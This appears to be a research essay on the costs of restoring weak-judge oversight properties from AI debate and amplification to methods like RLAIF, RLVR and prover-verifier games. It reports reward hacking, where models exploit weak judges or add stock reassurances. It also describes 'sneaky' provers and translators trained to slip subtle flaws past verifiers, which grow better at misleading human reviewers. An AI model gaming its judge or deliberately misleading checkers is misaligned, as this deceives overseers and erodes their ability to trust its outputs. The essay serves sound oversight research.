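# What it costs to restore oversight properties to methods descended from AI debate and amplification

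## What debate and amplification required, and how to count the cost of restoring it

Debate and iterated amplification are methods for training AI systems on questions that their human supervisors cannot answer or check unaided. Researchers at OpenAI proposed both in 2018. Ordinary training with human help needs a person who can demonstrate the task or recognise a good result, and no single person can do that for a proof thousands of pages long or for the security of a large computer network. In debate, a second AI system points out flaws in the first system's answer to the person. In amplification, the person breaks the question into parts and AI systems help with each one.

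Later training methods have much in common with debate and amplification. Models now judge and criticise other models' work, and split up tasks for them. But the later methods mostly leave out the features that would let a weaker supervisor catch a stronger system's mistakes. A retrofit is a change that restores one of those features. It usually has a cost, and the size of that cost depends heavily on what the retrofit is compared with.

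### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game between two AI agents with a human judge. Both agents see a question and each gives an answer, though the two answers may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to some limit. The judge reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and training pushes each agent towards whatever wins.

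"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two agents debating where a judge should go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped after Bob's opening answer might have thought Bali was obviously right, and one who stopped at the passport problem might have chosen Alaska. The agents don't have to list everything there is to know about beaches and temperatures, because they follow a single line of argument to a point the judge can settle. Alice must also keep her original answer, and she loses if she switches to Hawaii partway through.

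The case for debate comes partly from complexity theory, with the human judge modeled as an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's size. Working alone, such a judge can solve the problems in the class P. If it checks an answer supplied by one powerful agent, it can solve problems in NP. If it judges a debate of polynomially many turns between two perfect players, it can solve problems in PSPACE, the class of all problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Complexity theorists believe PSPACE is far larger than NP.

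For example, Alice states how many primes there are up to some enormous number, and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must also be false, and Bob picks a half whose count is false. Alice splits that half in the same way, Bob picks again, and they continue until they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add, subtract and check whether that one number is prime.

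That result concerns perfect players. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) pointed out that the original framework assumed an honest agent able to simulate AI systems for an exponential number of steps, and designed protocols in which a polynomial number is enough. This matters for cost because an honest agent has no real advantage if it can win only by doing an impossible amount of work.

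With human judges, debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as an empirical question, and their own test of it was small and involved no language and no human judge. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit and named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest agent and a lying agent took turns choosing the pixels, the judge picked the true label for 88.9% of images if the liar had to commit to one false label in advance, and 74.4% without that rule.

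### Iterated amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) starts from a human expert, H, and a model in training, X. H receives a question too hard for H to answer alone and writes a subquestion, which a copy of X answers. H reads that answer and writes another subquestion. After a fixed number of rounds, H answers the original question. X is then trained to produce that answer without the intermediate steps.

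At first X answers at random, so H is effectively working alone, and X learns to copy H's simplest answers. H can then use those answers from X to build slightly better ones, which X learns in turn. H working with several copies of X should always be slightly more capable than X alone. To save human time, another model learns to imitate how H chooses subquestions and combines the replies, and it generates most of the training data.

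To compare two designs for a public transit system, for example, H can ask copies of X which design is more useful, which costs more overall, and what could go wrong with each. The cost question divides further into questions about construction, maintenance and the disruption from building. H then has to weigh the answers, which requires value judgments about which risks are acceptable and how to compare benefits to different people. Christiano and colleagues insist on the human because nobody has an external measure of a good transit system, so the goal is defined only by how H combines the answers.

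Their experiments used five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, and a hand-written program in place of H. X was at most modestly slower to learn the puzzles than a model trained directly on correct answers. Computation per question roughly doubled, because generating each training answer took about as long as training on it. However, X needed only tens of thousands of worked decompositions, whereas direct training needed tens of millions of correct answers. Christiano and colleagues say the experiments don't test whether people can break up messy real problems.

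### Three oversight properties

The two proposals are closely related. Irving and colleagues came upon debate while trying to understand amplification better. Together, the proposals rely on three properties that a weaker supervisor can use.

The most basic property is weak-judge legibility, which is how reliably a weaker reader, human or model, can tell from an output whether it is correct. Debate is meant to secure it by narrowing the dispute until even a limited judge can rule on it, and amplification by giving H only pieces that H can understand. In amplification, legibility is a property of the training process more than of the finished model, because the decomposition disappears once training ends and X may reach its answers by shortcuts quite unlike H's steps.

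Human process checks are strongest in amplification, where a person chooses the subquestions and sees each reply before using it. In debate, the person judges an argument about the answer and need not see how either agent arrived at it. Both designs reduce the human work needed by training models to imitate people's decisions, so "human" meant that the imitated decisions were a person's, not that a person was involved at every step.

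Both methods also depend on incentives for honesty. If debate's central claim holds, a debater who lies gives the opponent a way to win. The rules don't force either debater to lie, since both may defend the same answer. Amplification has no opponent, so it relies on each copy of X having been trained only to answer the question it is given, with no stake in the answer to the larger question.

In 2018, these were design features that nobody had shown to work with people. Irving and colleagues worried that a judge might believe what she wanted to hear, or lose track of a debate a hundred statements long. Even a retrofit that takes few resources is therefore worthwhile only if it makes errors easier to catch.

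### What the later methods kept and dropped

Most of these methods use reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, each output receives a numerical reward, and training makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a second model trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model judges the answers instead of people, and its verdicts either serve as the reward directly or train a preference model that supplies it.

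*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced RLAIF to train a harmless assistant at Anthropic. A model wrote two responses to a provocative request, and another model chose the better one according to a written principle. A preference model was trained on about 183,000 of these machine comparisons and about 135,000 human comparisons on helpfulness. The assistant was then trained against that preference model. People influenced harmlessness only through a short list of principles and a few examples.

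The method has no opponent to argue against the chosen response, and it doesn't rely on the judge being weaker than the model it judges. Bai and colleagues say that AI supervision might keep up with powerful systems if the supervisor's capability grows in proportion, whereas debate assumes that a less capable judge can still supervise. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023), the judge could be the same size as the model in training, or even the checkpoint from which training began, and the result still beat a model trained on demonstrations alone. On ordinary measures, the RLAIF models performed about as well as models trained on human feedback in summarising and dialogue.

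This problem appears as reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task better. Bai and colleagues saw a mild form when they trained their assistant too long and it began adding stock reassurances to its replies, telling users that they were valued and cared for. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, argue that the problem gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model it judges, which is the case debate was meant to handle.

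RLAIF has a documented link to the 2018 debate and amplification proposals. Bai and colleagues cite both as specific proposals for "scaling supervision", which is also their stated aim, and thank Paul Christiano for discussions. Dario Amodei is an author of all three papers. By their account, however, RLAIF descends directly from RLHF. *Expert Survey* (2025) lists RLAIF, debate and amplification together as research directions, but this is evidence only of a shared purpose.

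Answer-only reinforcement learning on long reasoning drops different oversight properties. It is a form of reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answer against a known correct one or runs code against a set of tests. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the method under that name, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls that training stage a precursor of reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. These models write a chain of thought, the text a model produces while working towards an answer.

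*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes the bare version. The reward for a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero depended on whether the final answer was right and whether the reasoning sat between the proper markers, with no constraint on the content of the reasoning. The model's score on a mathematics competition for American school students rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning grew longer and became hard to read, sometimes mixing English and Chinese. Nobody had checked the steps, and the reward did not favour steps that a person could follow. DeepSeek-AI used this reward instead of model-based judges for reasoning tasks because it was hard to fool.

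The link between RLVR and amplification is resemblance. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) describes the common pattern: let a model think for longer than usual, train a new model to reproduce the improved result directly, and repeat. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, used this pattern, and Anthony and colleagues and Christiano each found it independently in 2017. Christiano and colleagues explain that amplification differs from the game-playing systems because those systems have an external objective, such as winning at Go. RLVR also has an external objective, in the form of the answer key. Christiano and colleagues add that nobody would need a human to propose the decomposition if there were an external measure of quality. That is reasonable for mathematics, but the transit system has no such measure.

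Agents that delegate to other agents also resemble amplification. A lead model divides a job, passes the parts to other models and assembles the results. This looks almost the same as H's routine, which Christiano and colleagues also call "delegation." But in amplification, a person, or a model trained to make that person's choices, decides how to split and combine the work. If the lead model has instead trained only on whether whole jobs succeed, there are no human decisions about those steps to inspect. The 2018 paper did foresee a sophisticated X taking over even the choice of subquestions, so the original idea allowed for some movement in this direction.

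### Three taxes and a conversion into compute

The cost of making a system aligned is usually called the alignment tax. LessWrong's reference entry *Alignment Tax* defines it as the extra cost relative to building an unaligned alternative, including developer time, computation and lost performance as well as money. The tax can range from zero, which leaves no reason to deploy the unaligned system, to the loss of all performance.

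Leike (2022), in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, drew on his experience at OpenAI to divide the cost in three:

- A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned baseline. The legibility tax, accuracy lost when a model trains to be correct and easy to check rather than only correct, is one kind.
- A development tax is the effort and expense of doing the alignment work, including researchers' time, computation and payment for human feedback.
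- A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time between having a pretrained model and having one that is aligned enough to release.

His examples come from InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained with human feedback to follow instructions. He guesses that its development cost was roughly 5–20% of GPT-3's, and notes that most of this would have been the same for a model ten times larger or smaller. The first pass through the pipeline took about nine months, but by 2022 OpenAI could reuse enough data and code to do it in three. The performance tax could be positive or negative. OpenAI measured losses on some question-answering and translation benchmarks, yet people on average preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

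Benchmark points are hard to compare across tasks, so Leike proposes converting a performance loss into computation. Suppose an aligned model scores lower than the unaligned model on some capability. The tax is the percentage of extra computation per question that the aligned model needs to match the unaligned model's score. If it must always write two answers and keep the better one to match that score, it uses twice the computation, so the tax is 100%.

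The same rule covers a model that needs extra attempts on only some tasks. If it needs k attempts on a fraction f of tasks and one on the rest, the tax is f × (k − 1) × 100%. Leike's second example, four attempts on 10% of tasks, has a tax of 30% by this rule. He gives 40%, apparently because he counted the first attempt, which the unaligned model also makes.

The conversion works only if more computation can recover the lost performance and something can pick out the better of two answers. Ord observes that extra computation at the time of use helps most where solutions can be checked objectively, and that many techniques for using it reach a plateau. If the aligned model plateaus below Z, no finite T exists. A three-point loss may therefore take little computation to recover on one task and be impossible to recover on another.

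Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, had earlier distinguished between performance, cost and date competitiveness. These categories closely but not exactly match Leike's taxes, since Kokotajlo's "cost" covers both building a system and running it. In what he called a hot take, he thought amplification was reasonably competitive on date and less so on cost and performance.

### Why the baseline decides the sign

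A tax is a difference between two systems, so the choice of baseline can turn a loss into a gain. For example, Kenton and colleagues trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems in three ways and measured its peak accuracy on held-out problems. The model reached 72.6% with a weaker AI judge and no opponent, 74.7% with an opponent that criticised each solution before the judge ruled, and 77.3% with rewards from known answers. Training with an opponent was therefore 2.1 percentage points better than training with the judge alone, but 2.6 points worse than training with known answers.

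With the opponent restored, the method scored 2.6 percentage points lower than RLVR, which trains on known answers, and 2.1 points higher than training with an AI judge. Which comparison applies depends on whether the developer could have used known answers. Where an answer key exists, as in much of mathematics and programming, a competitor would use RLVR, so the 2.6 points are a real loss. For summarising long documents or open-ended research there is no key, and the best available alternative is an AI judge that the model may learn to fool. Kenton and colleagues ran the answer-key version only as an approximate upper limit, reasoning that anyone who had such labels would simply train on them.

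The comparison also depends on when in training accuracy is measured. The figures above are peaks, and finding the peak requires known answers. A developer without them cannot tell when to stop training, and in these experiments accuracy under the unopposed judge fell with further training while accuracy under debate held up. Comparing peaks therefore favors the unopposed judge. Comparing early results would too, because debate took longer to reach its peak.

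The added cost of a retrofit also depends on whether it is compared with RLHF or RLAIF. Human labels are expensive, and developers adopted RLAIF partly to avoid paying for them. Having people check a small share of an AI judge's verdicts costs less than RLHF but more than RLAIF alone. For a developer deciding today, the relevant baseline is whatever it would otherwise do with the same task and budget.

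### Costs paid once and costs paid on every use

Debate and amplification, as their inventors described them, require nearly all their extra work during training. A trained debater can state its answer without an opponent or a judge. A model trained by amplification also answers directly, so the computation per question doubles only in training. Irving and colleagues asked whether learning to debate would use up capacity that a model could otherwise use to know the answer. They hoped not, partly because looking for counterarguments is a good way to think, but they left the question open. If it does use up capacity, the model will perform worse on every later answer.

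Which kind of cost dominates then depends on how much the system is used. In an invented example, an extra $10 million of training spread over a billion answers comes to one cent each. A reviewer who earns $30 an hour and spends five minutes on each answer adds $2.50 to every answer, however many there are. Leike's best-of-two model likewise doubles the computing bill for as long as anyone uses it. Ord makes the general point that using more computation at deployment shifts costs from the developer's one-off outlay to the running cost of each task.

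Some safety arguments require spending on debate both before and during deployment. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on an AI agent to do research inside an AI company. Debate training is supposed to make the agent honest, and training then continues throughout deployment to keep it honest. The developer would therefore keep paying for debate for as long as the agent is at work, even though no user ever sees a debate.

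## Training a model to convince a weak verifier: the legibility tax

Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct final answers gives a model no incentive to write solutions that others can follow. One remedy is to reward the model most for correct answers that a much smaller model also rates as convincing. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tested this on grade-school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024) and measured the resulting loss of accuracy. They called this loss a legibility tax, citing Leike's account of alignment taxes.

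Kirchner and colleagues adapt the prover-verifier game, which Anil, Zhang, Wu and Grosse introduced in 2021. Their method resembles debate but doesn't descend from it directly. They compare it to a single-turn debate in which both sides speak at once, except that the judge sees only one side's solution at a time. Because no opponent points out flaws, the judge has to learn to find them alone.

### The two roles and the reward

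A large model, the prover, writes a solution that ends in an answer. A much smaller model, the verifier, reads the problem and the solution and scores how likely the solution is to be correct. The aim is for the prover's work to be checkable, which means that two conditions hold:

- Completeness: on every problem, the helpful prover's solution is correct and the verifier accepts it.
- Soundness: the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that any prover of the same kind could write.

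No real pair of neural networks will meet these conditions exactly, so Kirchner and colleagues looked for a prover that is usually right and a verifier that accepts most of the prover's correct solutions and is hard to fool with a limited set of attacks.

The attacks come from the prover itself, which is instructed to play one of two roles. In the helpful role it solves the problem and explains each step. In the sneaky role it must slip in a subtle flaw that changes the answer. Early sneaky solutions were easy to spot. One, for a problem about how many glasses of lemonade Alex had left, opened with a discussion of the word "lemonade". A later solution was sound except for one step. It calculated the paint needed for 1,150 square feet, at 400 square feet a gallon, as 3.25 gallons instead of 2.875. It therefore rounded up to four gallons instead of three and gave Tom and Jerry's cost as $100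 each instead of $75.

Training alternates between the verifier and the prover, which use separate halves of the problems. In each round, the verifier learns to rank correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from the starting model and from the provers of earlier rounds, and then reinforcement learning trains the prover against that verifier. Both models return to their original weights at the start of every round, so only the growing collection of solutions carries over. Incorrect solutions that fooled the verifier in one round become its training data in the next, so the sneaky prover has to find new ways to fool it.

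The reward combines correctness with the verifier's score. For each problem and role, the prover writes a batch of solutions, and V′ is a solution's score minus the batch average. The reward is then:

- V′, if V′ is above zero and the solution fits the role (correct for helpful, incorrect for sneaky)
- −V′, if V′ is above zero and the solution doesn't fit the role
- −1, if V′ is zero or below, whatever the solution's correctness

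The last line matters for the tax because the helpful prover receives the full penalty for a correct solution if the verifier rates it less convincing than the batch average.

Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first. A solution that fitted its role earned the verifier's score, and any other earned a fixed penalty of −2. Training went worse with this reward. A very small classifier could tell helpful solutions from sneaky ones throughout training, which suggests that the roles had drifted into different styles and that the verifier could succeed by recognising the style instead of checking the mathematics. Under the first reward, the same kind of classifier did little better than chance by the last round. The comparison somewhat favours the first reward, because Kirchner and colleagues tuned the training settings for it and reused them for the second. Still,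 the change that looks most likely to protect accuracy seems to have produced a verifier whose approval is weaker evidence that a solution is correct.

### What answer-only training did to human readers

As a baseline, Kirchner and colleagues trained the same starting model with RLVR. It became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each question in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, even when the final answer was right.

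To measure the effect on readers, the researchers gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct, without a calculator, scratch paper or feedback on their judgements. Each contractor saw an equal mix of correct and incorrect solutions from every model, and the study collected 15,983 judgements. The contractors judged the starting model's solutions reliably, but they became less accurate and slower on solutions from the baseline after 3,000 and 7,000 training steps. They made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones, according to OpenAI's summary of the research, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

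The decline was steepest on questions the model could not solve reliably, where a reviewer is most useful. Length alone may explain some of the decline, since a reader with 45 seconds gets through less of a long solution.

### Sixty per cent against eighty

Training against the small verifier prevented this decline. The helpful prover's solutions stayed coherent, and contractors judged them more accurately and quickly with each round, until they judged them as well as the starting model's solutions. The prover's final accuracy was well above the starting model's but below the baseline's.

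Kirchner and colleagues plot these accuracies on a graph without stating them. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give them as 60% for the prover trained against a verifier and 80% for the baseline. OpenAI says the method achieved half the improvement that answer-only training did. These accounts can both be true if the starting model solved about 40% of the problems, which is within the range of the original graph. A fair estimate of the tax is therefore about 20 percentage points.

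Whether the legibility tax was worthwhile is less clear than the result suggests. The legible model is 60% accurate and the baseline 80%, so the legible model is wrong twice as often. Suppose that a hurried reviewer misjudges 15% of the legible model's solutions and 30% of the baseline's, and that these rates are the same for right and wrong solutions. Out of 100 answers from each model, the reviewer would approve 51 right and 6 wrong ones from the legible model, and 56 right and 6 wrong ones from the baseline. The same number of wrong answers gets through because the baseline makes half as many errors but the reviewer misses them twice as often.

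The calculation in that example is only a rough guide. Its error rates are invented, though their ratio follows OpenAI's "nearly twice". The real rates also come from a selected set of problems, because the study left out every problem on which a model's sampled solutions were all correct or all incorrect. Still, the calculation suggests that legibility gave little protection against a model's unintentional mistakes in easy mathematics. The argument for accepting the legibility tax therefore has to rest on harder work, where a reviewer who cannot follow a solution has no other way to judge it, or on models that produce misleading solutions on purpose.

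Kirchner and colleagues trained separate sneaky provers to deceive each round's small verifier, and these provers generally needed more training to succeed against verifiers from later rounds. People, however, got worse at spotting the sneaky prover's flaws as the rounds went on. A developer would deploy only the helpful prover, but the training also produces a model that is better at misleading people.

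### How weak the verifier can be

The main experiment used a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. Training went much the same way with verifiers that had up to about a sixtieth, though the larger ones were harder to fool. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's compute, none of the separately trained attackers found a weakness within 8,000 steps after the initial round. When it had a thousandth, two of the three kinds of attack kept working until the fourth round.

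The method failed outside that range. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable, and the resulting prover was weak and hard to read. In one solution to a question about the age of Shawna's father, it repeated phrases about "useful notations" and concluded that he had paid 385 dollars. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover was accurate but its solutions were hard to read, and the verifier did not become more robust from round to round.

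Kirchner and colleagues suggest a reason for each failure. A verifier that is too limited may be unable to check the work, however clearly the prover writes it, and one that closely resembles the prover makes mistakes that the sneaky prover can predict. They also warn that poor settings might explain both results, since they tuned the mixture of training solutions only for the thousandth-size verifier.

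If the equal-size result holds, a weak judge can help oversight as well as limit it. RLAIF can use a judge as large as the model in training, but in this experiment a judge that large failed to keep the solutions readable. Kirchner and colleagues varied the size of the verifier but not the prover, so their work doesn't show whether the useful range is a fixed ratio of verifier size to prover size. If it is, more capable provers will need larger verifiers, while the people those verifiers stand in for stay the same.

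### Why ideal players would pay no tax

The paper's Theorem 1 describes the game with perfect players. The verifier commits to a strategy first, and the prover then plays its best response. The two are in equilibrium when neither can gain by changing strategy. Under the theorem's assumptions, this happens exactly when they satisfy completeness and soundness.

Completeness requires the helpful prover to be right on every problem, so at equilibrium it has 100% accuracy, and training for correctness alone could not do better. The proof depends on an idealised reward that ranks any solution that fits the prover's role above any that doesn't, whatever scores the verifier gives them. If the helpful prover gave a wrong answer to any problem, it could raise its reward by switching to a correct solution, which the proof assumes exists, so it would not be at equilibrium. Soundness follows similarly,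 because if the verifier gave any credit to a wrong solution, the sneaky prover would write that solution, and the verifier would do worse than if it had rejected it.

The measured tax must therefore come from differences between the experiment and the theorem. Real language models can produce only some of the solutions that the theorem allows, and training is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. The reward used in practice also breaks the theorem's ranking, because it penalises correct solutions that do not convince the verifier. Another likely cause is that one model plays both roles. The helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, and Kirchner and colleagues think this may be because it shares its weights with a model that is learning to be wrong.

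But the theorem is weaker support for a tax-free method than it may appear, because part of the result comes from how Kirchner and colleagues define completeness. Kim and Lee object that this definition mixes up correctness and checkability, since a model can get some problems wrong and still give checkable proofs for the ones it gets right.

A more serious limitation is that the theorem places no bound on the verifier's ability. It allows a verifier that classifies every solution perfectly, which is not a weak verifier. With a weak verifier, some correct answers may have no proof that it can follow, and a prover that must convince it would lose accuracy on those problems even with flawless training. The theorem shows that the game itself does not impose a legibility tax, but the verifier's weakness still could.

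In the game from Anil and colleagues, the prover sends one message and the verifier decides. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) shows that this game's equilibria may not match valid proof systems without certain restrictions, such as requiring the prover to always send the same message for the same problem. Because the prover sends only one message, the game can also handle only problems in NP, while debate can reach PSPACE. Checkability training therefore restores a weak judge but not debate's extended argument.

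### The price in extra computation

We can apply Leike's conversion to this gap by letting the 60% model attempt each problem twice. If the attempts are independent, both fail with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. A selector that always picks a correct solution when there is one then gives 84%, slightly more than the baseline's 80%. Writing two solutions for every problem is a 100% tax. If the selector can check the first solution before the model writes a second, only 40% of problems need another attempt, and the tax falls to 40%.

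These figures are close to a best case, and they compare the legible model with a baseline that gets only one attempt. A competitor who used the same budget for two attempts from the 80% model, with the same perfect selector, would reach 96%.

The assumption of independence is wrong for this experiment. In each round, the prover's 128 sampled solutions were either all correct or all incorrect on around a third of the problems. That would almost never happen if every attempt at every problem had a 60% chance of success. Some problems are easy for the model and others are nearly impossible, and repeated attempts add little chance of solving the nearly impossible ones.

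Repeated attempts can help much less when some problems are far harder than others. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the example of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on 128 competition problems from the MATH benchmark. On average, the model solves a problem on 27% of attempts. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at each would produce at least one correct solution for 96% of them. The measured solve rates imply that ten attempts would do so for only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

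Two invented cases show how this could affect the legibility tax. Suppose the 60% model always solves half of its problems and has a one-in-five chance of solving each of the others on any attempt. Two attempts bring it to 68%, and it needs five to pass 80%, so the tax is 400%. Now suppose it solves three quarters of its problems four times in five and never solves the rest. Its score then can't exceed 75%, so no amount of extra computation will get it to 80%.

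The selector is the other weak point. Call the chance that a solution is correct p, the chance that the verifier accepts a correct solution t, and the chance that it accepts a wrong one f. With a = tp and s = a + f(1 − p), the chance of ending with a correct solution after N attempts is:

(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

This is Iyengar's formula for a selector that picks at random among the accepted solutions. As the number of attempts N grows, the result approaches a/s, the share of accepted solutions that are correct. With p at 60%, a verifier that accepts 90% of correct solutions and 20% of wrong ones gives 75% after two attempts and 82% after three. If it instead accepts 40% of wrong solutions, the limit is 77%, which is below the baseline. At this p, the model can reach 80% only if the verifier accepts wrong solutions less than three eighths as often as correct ones.

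Existing selection methods often fail to pick a correct answer even when one of the attempts is right. Iyengar reports that when Llama-3-8B-Instruct attempts MATH problems many times, at least one attempt is right on 98% of the problems, but choosing the most common answer solves only about 43%. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) describes the same problem for voting and for learned scoring models, both of which stop improving before 100 attempts. Adding judges may not help much because their errors coincide. On one set of MATH problems, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight AI judges.

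Accurate selection matters even more when a wrong answer does harm. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) examines programs that pass a basic set of tests but fail a more thorough one. Weaker models produced these false successes more often, and many could not match a single attempt by a stronger model even with unlimited tries. When faulty programs carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten. If the penalty exceeded the value of a correct program, the best number could be zero.

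Checkability training has an advantage here because it produces a selector, the verifier, along with the prover. Kirchner and colleagues had the verifier choose the highest-scoring solution from sets that were half correct and half incorrect, and it chose better in later rounds. The verifier is a thousandth of the prover's size, so it costs very little to run. The main expense would be generating the extra solutions, which the developer would have to pay for on every question. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that prover-verifier games have so far served mainly as a training device, whereas the Self-Proving Models method uses a fixed verifier to check each answer at the time of use.

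### How far the measurement reaches

The 20-point gap comes from one dataset of fairly easy problems with standardised solutions. The method also needs known answers to train the verifier and reward the prover, so anyone who can use it could use RLVR instead. The method therefore cannot be used directly on the open-ended questions that motivated debate and amplification. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained to be legible on problems with known answers would stay legible elsewhere, but they did not test this.

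Some of the human evidence is unreliable because it comes from an earlier pilot with only ten contractors. They had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected the results. The finding that people got worse at spotting sneaky flaws comes from this pilot, as does the human test of the equal-size verifier. The main comparison between the baseline and the helpful prover comes from the larger study, which assigned solutions at random.

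The design may also have made the tax too large. The prover's chain of thought was also its proof, so the same text had to help the prover find the answer and help a small verifier check it. Kirchner and colleagues say their measurement may be "overly pessimistic" for this reason. They suggest letting one model reason freely and training another to rewrite the result as a readable proof, which Kim and Lee have since done. Training of the baseline could also have stopped earlier, when the model was less accurate but easier to read, although nobody has a principled way to choose when to stop.

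Kim and Lee found a larger tax in a smaller replication, which trained Llama-2-7b-chat on similar problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier. The starting model solved 9.6% of the test problems. Answer-only training raised this to 57.0%, while prover-verifier training raised it to 22.3%, about a quarter of the improvement, compared with half at OpenAI. If attempts were independent and a perfect selector chose among them, the legible model would need four attempts to match the answer-only model, a tax of 300%.

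It is hard to say how much of the difference is due to the method. Kim and Lee changed the reward, gave the sneaky prover the correct answer, used a different reinforcement learning algorithm and stopped after four rounds. Their verifier had about a fifth of the prover's parameters, so the two were much closer in size than in OpenAI's main experiment. They also suggest that the tax may be mainly due to the lack of private reasoning before the proof. The replication is evidence that this kind of training imposes a tax, but it does little to establish the tax's typical size.

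A similar trade-off appears when the easily checked output is a program. *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool* (2025) describes models that answer questions using Prolog, a programming language based on logical rules. Rewarding only the result of running the program gave the highest accuracy, but the models learned to reason in ordinary language and write a minimal program at the end. Adding rewards for the program's structure and meaning led them to put more of the reasoning into Prolog, where a reader can inspect it, but lowered accuracy, probably because several rewards are harder to satisfy together than one. The training did not involve a small verifier, which suggests that part of the legibility tax may come from adding a second goal of any kind.

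In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) looked for the pattern in models that other developers had already trained. They gave small models the opening part of a stronger model's reasoning and tested whether the small models could finish the problem. Across some 84,000 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models, the more accurate models tended to be somewhat less helpful to the small ones, with a correlation of −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B had the highest accuracy but ranked eleventh in helpfulness. Kimi-K2-Thinking was a clear exception, with the third-highest accuracy and the most helpful reasoning. Because the models differ in many ways besides accuracy, the correlation does not estimate how much accuracy a model loses when it is trained to be legible.

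## Rewarding a second output: translated solutions and confessions

A developer can leave the reward for the answer unchanged and train a model, with a separate reward, to write a second text for whoever has to check the work. This way, the model doesn't have to find the answer and prove it in the same text. Researchers have tried two kinds: a rewritten solution that a weak verifier can follow, and a confession in which the model reports whether it broke any instructions.

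Separate rewards keep a model from increasing its reward for the second text by giving a worse answer. But rewarding the second text separately also doesn't train the model to make its answers clearer or better behaved, so any gain in oversight has to come from what the second text reveals.

### A solver and a translator

Kim and Lee designed their method to remove the legibility tax. They train a solver with RLVR and then freeze it. A second model, the translator, reads the problem and the solver's solution, then rewrites the solution for a small verifier. The rewrite must end with the solver's answer. The solver and translator both start as Llama-2-7b-chat.

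As in the original game, the translator also has a sneaky role, in which it sees the correct answer and argues for a different one. Training alternates between the translator and the verifier for eight rounds.

The reward depends on v′, the verifier's score for a translation compared with three other translations of the same solution. Kim and Lee scale each group of four scores to have an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. The translator then receives:

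- −2, if the translation doesn't fit its role (a faithful translation changes the solver's answer, or a sneaky one gives the correct answer)
- −2, if it fits the role but v′ is zero or below
- v′, if v′ is above zero and the translation is either sneaky or a faithful version of a correct solution
- −v′, if v′ is above zero and the translation is a faithful version of an incorrect solution

The last line only weakly discourages the translator from making wrong answers convincing. In a group of four, v′ can't exceed about 1.7, so −v′ is always better than −2. A translator with a wrong answer therefore gets a higher reward for an above-average score than for a below-average one. Its reward is highest just above the average, and making the error easy to see doesn't increase it. This matters because the trained solver is wrong on 43% of the test problems.

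Kim and Lee also prove a theorem about an idealised version of their game. At equilibrium, the translator always keeps the solver's answer, and the verifier accepts correct solutions and rejects every incorrect one. The theorem doesn't limit how often the solver can be wrong. Like the theorem about the original game, it also places no limit on the verifier's ability.

### An accuracy that is almost guaranteed

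On 1,024 grade-school math problems, the solver scored 57.0% and the translated solutions scored 56.9%, a difference of one problem. The translator gave the same answer as the solver 99.8% of the time, so it changed about two answers.

The high rate of agreement is little evidence that the translator explains solutions well, because Kim and Lee put the solver's final answer into the translator's instructions and tell it to end with that answer. A model that can copy a number will keep almost all of the solver's accuracy, however good or bad its explanation is. A better test is whether the translations are easier to check.

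The evidence on that point is thin. Kim and Lee did not test the translations on people. They observe that the translations generally became shorter and more structured over the rounds. The sneaky translator also needed more training to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, which suggests that the verifier had become harder to fool. In a preliminary experiment with a verifier a third of the size, they saw little improvement in legibility.

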